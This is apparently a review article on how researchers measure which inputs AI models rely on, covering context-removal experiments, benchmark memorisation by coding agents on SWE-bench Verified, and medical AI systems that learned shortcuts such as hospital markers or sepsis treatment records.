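loss = −log P(correct verdict, E* | c, S) − log P("not enough information", no citation | c, S without E*).

Three other language models first search for evidence that the annotators missed, so that the training doesn't teach the model to ignore a sentence that settles the claim. After REAL training, immediate sensitivity on FEVER was 99.1%, and initial accuracy was only half a point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Sensitivity was above 92% on the other three collections, although the model had trained only on FEVER. But initial accuracy on the climate claims was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

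These scores are partly a result of training the model on the test's own procedure. REAL rewards it for declining when evidence is missing, and Fact-Ablated Evaluation measures how often it does so. Declining is useful in deployment, where a search may miss the relevant document. But the evaluation doesn't directly test whether the model follows evidence that contradicts what it remembers. Reversing the evidence, as Windisch did with the trial abstracts, would test this.

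### Removing the context of a scientific study

A series of removals can also measure how much information an AI system needs to do research work. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had Claude Opus 5 write simple prediction programs for problems from published deep-learning studies. The problems included estimating finger forces from nerve signals and classifying genetic variants. The score for each program was

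strength = (program's score − trivial score) / (published deep-learning score − trivial score),

where the trivial score usually comes from predicting the same value every time. This has the same form as retention above chance, with the published result in place of the full score. In the main experiment, the median strength over 36 problems was 0.955.

Ellington and colleagues then removed context from nine problems in eight levels. Every level included the scoring rule and the names and types of the data columns.

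| Level | Text from the paper | Training data | Test inputs | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full text | All | Yes | 0.88 |
| 2 | Abstract | All | Yes | 0.83 |
| 3 | None | All | Yes | 0.82 |
| 4 | Abstract | Half | Yes | 0.80 |
| 5 | Abstract | A tenth | Yes | 0.62 |
| 6 | Abstract | None | Yes | 0.17 |
| 7 | Abstract | None | No | 0.00 |
| 8 | None | None | No | 0.00 |

The abstract returns at level 4, so the levels do not simply remove more information at each step. The effect of halving the data is therefore measured by comparing level 4 with level 2. One problem is missing from levels 4 to 6. On the eight problems with scores at every level, the median score falls from 0.86 at level 2 to 0.80 at level 4.

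Only levels 6, 7 and 8 differ significantly from level 1. Every problem got worse at these levels, which gives the lowest p-value the test can produce with eight problems. The lack of significance at level 5 is much less informative. The median problem lost 0.12 there, but with only eight problems, the test can't establish a drop of that size unless nearly all of them get worse.

The zeros at levels 7 and 8 follow from the design. Without test inputs, the program has only an arbitrary identifier for each case, so it can do little better than predict the same value every time, which is roughly what a strength of zero means. The sharp drop between levels 5 and 6 is more informative. At level 6, Claude Opus 5 had the real test inputs but no examples to learn from, so it had to rely on the abstract and its general scientific knowledge, and the median strength was only 0.17.

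The plateau over the first three levels is harder to interpret. The data may have been enough without the paper, or Claude Opus 5 may have seen the papers during training, in which case deleting the text would not have removed the information. The same uncertainty applies to tests on published coding tasks.

A curve also cannot show the value of information that is missing from every level. In the main experiment, each problem came with a description, which the eight-level series left out. The description of the finger-force problem included a request for a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The median strength was 1.01 with that description and 0.15 at level 1 without it, even though level 1 included the text of the paper.

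### Predicting people's choices

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information from the input to settle a dispute about models that predict human decisions. Critics had argued that such models mostly continue patterns in a person's earlier choices and ignore what the experiment is about. Oh and Gobet trained language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments written out as text. A typical prompt describes the rules, then lists what the participant saw, chose and was told on each trial, and the model predicts the next choice.

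Oh and Gobet tested eight models on 27 of the experiments and measured

retention = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from giving each option the same probability. Removing the instructions left an average retention of 0.84. Next, they replaced the content of each trial with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" and kept the layout, and retention fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices left, it was −0.26. About three quarters of the total loss came from masking the content.

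The result is strong evidence that these models use what the participants saw and were told, but weaker evidence about whether earlier choices contain enough information to predict the next one. A negative retention means that the predictions were worse than even odds, but this measure heavily penalises misplaced confidence. For example, a model that gives 90% probability to an option people choose 60% of the time is right more often than not, yet its loss is 0.98, compared with 0.69 for even odds. The models had not trained on prompts with placeholders, so the unfamiliar text may have made them overconfident. Retraining them on choices alone would give a fairer estimate of how well earlier choices predict the next one.

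The average curve falls at every step, but this holds for only 18 of the 27 individual experiments. In five of the other nine, the only rise is between two conditions that are both at or below chance, where differences mean little. The remaining four show genuine reversals, in which the models predicted better after more of the prompt was removed.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials while keeping their content. Shuffling barely changed the trained models' predictions in an experiment with independent trials, where people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects. It did change the predictions in another experiment, where each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer.

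## Stored knowledge: what coding agents draw on beyond the task they are given

Deleting text from a prompt does not remove what the model learned in training. If the model still succeeds, it may be using the remaining text or its stored knowledge, which is whatever it retains from training and can use without the prompt supplying it. Stored knowledge acts like an overlapping input that experimenters cannot remove, because it sits in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Companies also seldom publish the training data that would show what this knowledge includes.

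The problem is acute for coding agents, which are language models that can search a software project, edit its files and run programs. Developers train these models on public code, and the best-known test of coding agents also comes from public code. Researchers have three main ways of exposing stored knowledge:

- Withhold the code and ask a question that should require it. A right answer must come from stored knowledge or from clues in the remaining text.
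- Reveal the task bit by bit, and note when the model mentions details that nobody has shown it yet.
- Disguise familiar names but keep the program's behaviour the same. The agent still has everything the task requires, so a drop in performance suggests that it had been relying on recognising the code.

Withholding and revealing information can show what a model can recall. Disguise, an input ablation that replaces a name with a new one, comes closer to showing whether the model's score depends on recall.

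### SWE-bench Verified

Most of this research uses SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 resolved issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. After the agent edits the code, the benchmark runs tests that the agent can't see. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. Project maintainers have a stricter standard and reject some code that passes the tests.

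In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, filtered out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, and published a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It quickly became the standard test. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) found that by September 2025 the public leaderboard had 133 entries, most of them from companies, and a top score of 76.8%. An agent has practically no chance of fixing a bug by guessing, so these scores need no correction for chance.

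### Naming the faulty file without the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models could identify which file needed changing from the project's name and the issue text, without seeing the code. The projects had an average of 764 Python files, so a blind guess would almost never be right. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

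A model can do this without having memorised the issue. Some issues mention the file, and anyone who knows Django, a framework for building websites and one of the 12 projects, could guess that a bug in database queries is somewhere in the database folder. Liang and colleagues therefore excluded issues that contained file paths or import statements, and compared the results with those on other collections of issues. The table shows the two models that did best on SWE-bench Verified after this filtering.

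| Issues | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 66% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63% | 65% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 47% |
| Seven other popular projects | 47% | 42% |

Liang and colleagues infer that models have memorised particular tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects. The filtered figures support the first claim much better than the second. If knowing the projects were the main advantage, the models should have done well on newer issues from the same projects, but they did only 3 to 5 points better there than on other popular projects. With fewer than 200 issues in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The 20-point gap between o3's results on SWE-bench Verified and on the newer issues is more than four standard errors.

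The newer issues might be harder to match to the right file, for example if developers have since moved files around. The careful selection of tasks for SWE-bench Verified is a less likely explanation, because both models did nearly as well on the rest of SWE-bench.

Liang and colleagues ran two further tests for memorised code. In one, they deleted from a file the functions that the original fix had changed and asked models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the original code, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. In the other test, they gave models only the lines just before a change and asked them to continue the code. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of the tasks. That range is harder to interpret because some changes are short and predictable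 and the test had no newer code for comparison.

### Revealing the task bit by bit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, added task information in stages instead of removing it. Human experts split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces of information and ordered them from general to specific. The model first saw the task's ID and a few general pieces, with no access to the project's files, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model had mentioned anything true and specific to the task that was not yet in the prompt. They then either revealed more pieces or asked the model for further details.

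Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recovered part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is stronger evidence because the 65% includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows the project could have worked out from the issue. Running the same procedure on issues from after the models' training would show how often models infer the file or function this way.

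### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen the solutions, and many of the tests were unfair.

To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5, which had the answers, question three other models over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the old and new patterns for checking usernames and the line number of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for another task from a short snippet of its description. These examples show that the models have memorised some solutions, but they can't be used to estimate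 how often this happens because OpenAI chose them as strong cases.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required details missing from the issue. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

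Faulty tests make memory more valuable, because they can require a name that the task doesn't give, and a model that has memorized the original code can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

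The faulty tasks in the audit number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If solving them required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 93.9%, according to a discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have remembered the details or be good at guessing which names a project's developers would choose.

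OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

### Disguising the code

None of this shows how much of an agent's score depends on memory. An agent that could recite a fix might still read the code and work the fix out. To measure the dependence, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises a project in four ways:

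1. Rewording. A language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that every requirement is still there.
2. Renaming. The system gives new names to the project's own files, classes, functions and variables, but leaves Python's built-in names and outside libraries alone. It replaces names word by word, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" would become "Ledger" in other names too. The agent sees only the new names. The system translates its commands back, and the original code runs underneath.
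3. Reordering. Functions and classes appear in a different order within their file, as far as the dependencies between them allow.
4. Rewriting. A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but does the same thing, bug included.

Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that should pass still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. They made three disguised versions of every task and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of the 500 tasks that a simple agent solved with each of three models.

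| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

The full disguise lowered the three scores by 8.4, 11.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. The range of 6.0 to 14.4 points that Chen and colleagues report therefore combines results from two sets of tasks. All four agents kept most of their original scores. Since the chance score is practically zero, retention is the disguised score divided by the original score, which was 0.92 for DeepSeek, 0.81 for GPT-5.1, 0.76 for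 GPT-5.4-mini and 0.75 for Gemini.

Renaming alone accounts for the whole drop for DeepSeek, most of it for GPT-5.1 and more than half of it for GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison between the four changes is uneven, though, because Chen and colleagues applied the renaming to the whole project but, to save computing time, reordered and rewrote only code connected with the original fix.

The disguise also raised the average number of actions per task, from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. For the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues break down in full, between 81.6% and 83.6% of the extra actions were exploration, such as searching, reading files and running small experiments. In one Django task, the agent with the original code went almost straight to the right folder and finished in 37 actions. With the disguised code, it listed directories,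 read tests and configuration files, and took 217 actions to reach the same fix.

A smaller experiment with 144 questions about three other projects showed a similar pattern. Disguising the projects lowered the quality score of GPT-5.4-mini's answers from 70.4 to 65.7, again mostly because of the renaming. DeepSeek's score barely changed, but the model needed 43% more actions.

### Newer tasks as a control

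Chen and colleagues tested whether disguising code makes it harder to understand, which could lower an agent's performance whether or not it has seen the original. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that date from after its release, so it could not have memorised the fixes. It solved 17.27% of them with the original code and the same share with the disguised code. They conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve.

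The equal pass rates make a drop of 11 points unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The rates come from one model, which solved only 19 of 110 tasks (17.27%) in each condition. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes, and the same proportion here would be four or five tasks. If the disguise made four solved tasks fail and four failed tasks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the net change would be about 5.5 tasks either way, which includes a loss of four or five.

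The number of actions is more informative because it uses all 110 tasks, not just the 19 successes. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 8% on the newer tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If strange names were equally confusing in any project, the two increases should have been closer. Chen and colleagues also found that the extra work was greater in old and widely used projects, which a model is more likely to have learned in training. However, the newer tasks were much harder for this model, and an agent that will fail anyway may stop before the names cause much extra work.

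### Are the new names themselves a burden?

A name in a program also describes the thing it labels. The name `QuerySet` indicates that the class holds the results of a query, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. The renaming therefore removes a familiar cue and also inserts a false one, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A programmer who had never seen Django would probably also find the renamed version harder to follow.

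*RepoMirage* (2026) also alters the projects in a benchmark while preserving their behaviour, but does so to make tasks require more reasoning about the project as a whole. A drop in the score could therefore indicate weak reasoning or, on Chen and colleagues' interpretation, lost familiarity.

Replacing the original names with accurate new ones would help separate the two explanations. If an agent did just as badly when `QuerySet` became something like `LookupResults`, misleading names could not be the cause. Researchers could also disguise many tasks from projects that no model has seen, where any drop in performance would have to come from the names.

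The opposite problem is that the disguise may not keep an agent from using all its stored knowledge. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of how well language models restore the original names in deliberately obscured code, warns that a model may recognise the code from its context and recall the names. An agent that does this keeps its advantage, so the drop in its score understates how much it relies on memory. Because errors are possible in both directions, the 6 to 11 points on the full benchmark are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the contribution of stored knowledge.

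### Evidence from newer models

The models that Chen and colleagues tested were small, cheap or about a year old by late 2026. There is some evidence that stronger models have come to depend less on memorised solutions. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed contaminated tasks instead of disguising them. It counted a task as contaminated if the model could complete distinctive snippets of the project's code and the original fix was still in the project at the end of the model's training period. Removing those tasks lowered the scores of the leading models of 2023 by as much as 42.5% of their original value, but the drop had shrunk to 5.2% by 2025.

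The reduction was larger on difficult tasks. On those rated at one to four hours of work, the scores of the ten best entries each fell by at least 20% of their original value. However, the samples are small. The top entry solved 19 of 42 such tasks before the filtering and 9 of the 25 left after it, a difference well within the range of chance. The ten declines are not independent evidence, because the entries faced nearly the same tasks. The remaining tasks may also differ in difficulty from those filtered out, because most are ones whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote. Some may still be contaminated, since a model's training data could include a web discussion of the fix.

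Anthropic used a similar filter for Claude Mythos Preview, dropping every problem that any of the compared models seemed to have memorised. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that this removed between 8% and 15% of the problems and narrowed the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13 points before filtering, so memorisation that the filter can detect does not explain most of it.

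The most recent evidence is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which tested ten coding agents on sequences of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. It measured memorisation separately by showing each model the first 40% of a block of changed code and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the blocks almost word for word, Claude Fable 5 15.1% and Claude Opus 5 14.1%. GPT-6 Astra reproduced only 1.7%, and the other models from outside Anthropic reproduced that much or less, so large differences between companies' models persist. Newer models have not necessarily memorised less, since Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, reproduced 4.9%.

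This memory did not noticeably help the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 4.6 percentage points fewer sequences in the 56 projects it had partly memorised than in the others. It mostly wrote its own code. For the 27 blocks it could recite exactly, its solutions contained an average of 20% of the original lines. Similarly, the language models in Windisch's study of cancer trials could often answer from the title but followed the abstract when they had it.

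Cuadron and Gupta do not conclude that memory has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 17.6 points worse in the memorised projects to 7.9 points better, and the one for Claude Opus 5 extends to 21.9 points better. Both intervals include an advantage of 6.0 points, the size of the smallest drop that SchrodingerRepo produced, and the interval for Claude Opus 5 also includes advantages as large as the other drops. The test also covers only verbatim memory. An agent that can't recite any code may still know which folder contains the database functions, and renaming probably disrupts this looser familiarity most.

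### What to expect on private code

Remembering the fix for a particular old bug is almost useless in deployment, because the project has already fixed it. Any part of an agent's score that depends on such memories will not carry over to new work, even in the same project. Knowing how Django is organised, however, is useful for anyone who works on Django or builds a website with it. For those users, the agent's score on the disguised version would underestimate how well it performs.

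A company with private code has neither advantage, except where that code uses public libraries. The experiments suggest that an agent working on private code would solve somewhat fewer tasks than its score on well-known projects implies, but not that it would fail at most of them. The added cost could be more noticeable than the lost successes, because companies usually pay for models by the amount of text, and the full disguise made the models read 2.4 to 3.6 times as much. The increase might be smaller in a real private project, where the names are unfamiliar but describe what the code does.

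A company can check this without disguising anything by taking issues its own programmers have already resolved, restoring the code to its state before each fix, having the agent attempt the issue, and running the tests that came with the fix. If neither the code nor the issues have ever left the company, the agent can't have memorised the fixes.

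## When the inputs in use differ from those in the laboratory

A model's dependence on an input causes a failure only if something happens to that input in use, as in the hypothetical example of the pen-mark classifier. The input can stop predicting the answer, arrive in poor condition or not arrive at all. It can also contain what staff already suspect, so that the model's output adds little to what they know. The best-known examples come from medicine and are several years old, and reviews of many systems suggest that smaller losses in performance are more typical.

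### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. A model trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

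At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospital an X-ray came from was therefore a strong clue to its label.

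Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so blanking out the token would have left many other cues.

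Knowing the hospital is enough for a high score on the combined test set. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. At the rates above, about 73% of such pairs consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, which the rule ranks correctly. In about 2%, the hospitals are reversed and the rule is wrong. The remaining 25% are ties because both patients come from the same hospital. The total is 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

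This also changes how to interpret the drop from 0.931 to 0.815. Recognising the hospital does not help when all the X-rays come from the same one, and the network's AUC was 0.805 on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. Its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either. The move to a new hospital probably did little to reduce the network's ability to recognise pneumonia, which the combined score of 0.931 had overstated. The Indiana figure is imprecise, though, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

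Networks trained on data from one hospital lost some performance at others. The one trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but chance could explain those drops.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

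| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap practically disappears when the rates are equal. This experiment has an advantage over input ablation because it removes only the connection between the cue and the answer and leaves every image intact, so no network had to classify an unnatural picture. The rise in the third column is well established, but the fall in the last column is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unequal one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

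Building a model for one hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. A network also identified without error whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

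### COVID-19 models trained on two sources

The early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger cue because several research groups took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their negative images were the NIH's 112,120 X-rays from before the pandemic, and their positive ones came from an online collection of about 400 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers.

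The networks had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from these sources and 0.76 on X-rays from Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on images from the original sources, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The networks retained (0.76 − 0.5) / (0.992 − 0.5) = 53% of their above-chance AUC in the first case and 40% in the second. The second result surprised the researchers because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. However, the two sets of images came from separate archives compiled at different times.

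A fall like this could also occur because patients whose X-rays appear in journals have more visible disease than patients who merely tested positive. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish data so that patients counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it also appeared in simpler models.

They then edited images to see what the networks were using. Maps of the influential pixels often highlighted the left-right markers, whose style differed between sources, so they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. Its estimate for the positive image fell from above 99.99% to 98.8%, which would not change the diagnosis. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the estimates almost always changed far less. Moving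 a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimate, but only to about 1%. These edits to individual images show that the markers and the shoulders affected the output, but not how many diagnoses depended on them.

Some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets, so positioning may have contributed to the networks' external AUC of 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That is plausible, although they did not measure how much positioning contributed.

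A lower laboratory score can be a better guide to performance in use. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the hospital system that supplied its training data. On three outside collections, with different populations and makes of scanner, it scored 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79. The alarm threshold also carried over reasonably well. The same setting caught 51% of cases in the original system and 45% to 52% elsewhere. That is too few for the model to rule out COVID-19, but a hospital could have known this in advance.

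Researchers can now look for such cues before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to a single kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of them can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports both cues in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, a Spanish collection related to the source of the positive images that DeGrave and colleagues had paired with another archive. The pairing may therefore have caused more of the problem than the images themselves, although these tests can't detect cues that nobody has built a detector for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* takes a broader approach, with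 free software that checks large collections and suggests which images a person should review.

### Photographs that the system rejected

The next failure did not depend on a misleading cue. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors find it late. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to examine a photograph of their eyes. A Google system could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

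Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. They found that the clinics could not always supply images of the quality the model required. Developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the model rejected more than a fifth of the images because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

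Rejecting an unreadable photograph is safer than guessing, just as GPT-4o was right to refuse to diagnose from a missing scan. But staff told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses also spent time retaking pictures, and some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes.

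Accuracy on readable images excludes the images a system rejects. If a system accepts 79% of images and is right on 90% of those, it gives a correct answer for only about 71% of all images.

The internet connection also caused problems, because the system sent each photograph to a remote server. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and staff in one clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours. Developers could have anticipated some of these problems by running an input ablation that darkened or blurred the test photographs and delayed their arrival, and by counting refusals and waiting times as well as wrong answers.

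*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of 7,651 patients at nine sites, found that the diagnoses themselves were accurate in Thai clinics. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while regional retina specialists who looked at the same images caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

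This study enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, so it probably overlapped with the fieldwork Google published in April 2020, although people often treat it as a later success that made up for an earlier failure. More likely, the system diagnosed well when it received a usable photograph, and the clinics often struggled to supply one. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes staff couldn't photograph, so its accuracy figures don't cover some of the hardest patients.

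Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the study did not establish the expected benefits, such as patients being more likely to attend a follow-up appointment if they get an instant result. There may also be no specialist available to see them. Google responded to the fieldwork by working with local staff to design new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases.

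### Inputs that contain what staff already suspect

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show the tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network might miss new patients in an emergency department, who don't yet have a tube. External validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it, might not reveal the problem. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so the network could score well in all of them and still miss untreated patients.

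The self-driving planners had the same weakness when they relied on the car's speed, which reflected a human driver's decision to brake. In hospital records, the corresponding inputs are tests and treatments, which staff order because they suspect a medical problem.

The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic supplied the model as part of its record-keeping software, which many US hospitals use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

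Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

Timing explains part of the difference between the two sets of AUCs. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also counted scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. By then, staff have often begun to act, and the record includes their actions.

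In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this using more than 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after staff had started to test for sepsis or treat it, the model did about as well as guessing. This exclusion resembles an input ablation by time, because it withholds everything that entered the record after staff began to suspect sepsis. It also changes which patients and moments the test covers, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of any single input.

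Both results concern one hospital and the original version of the model. Epic released a revised version in 2022. The health news site STAT reported at the time that the company had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but it would not alone prevent the model from learning to copy the staff. A hospital that evaluates any such model needs to separately score the predictions made before treatment.

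### How common large losses are

These cases became famous because they were bad, so they don't show what usually happens. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* gives a better idea for one field, covering 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration or death in intensive care. On average, the AUC was 0.037 lower at new hospitals (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140.

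A typical model in this field therefore performs slightly worse at a new hospital, but a hospital can't assume that its own model will be typical. The averages also come from a small and unusual group of studies. Only 84 of the 572 studies tested their models at another hospital, and 70 of those 84 used one or both of the same two public US databases. The share of studies with such a test rose from about 7% in 2018 to 24% by the end of the review period.

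The AUC can also make a model's move to a new hospital look more successful than it was. The review describes a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which the AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organisers also used a measure that rewarded alarms in a useful time window, and on it the models scored worse there than a model that made no predictions.

Evidence on medical imaging is less reliable. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) reports a median fall in AUC of about 0.09 across 100 studies of eye photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans. However, it describes a search of ten years of literature that found exactly 100 records, all of them eligible, which is hard to believe for such a large field. The figure should carry little weight until another review confirms it, and so should the finding that a study's reported features, such as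 training set size, did not help predict how much performance would fall.

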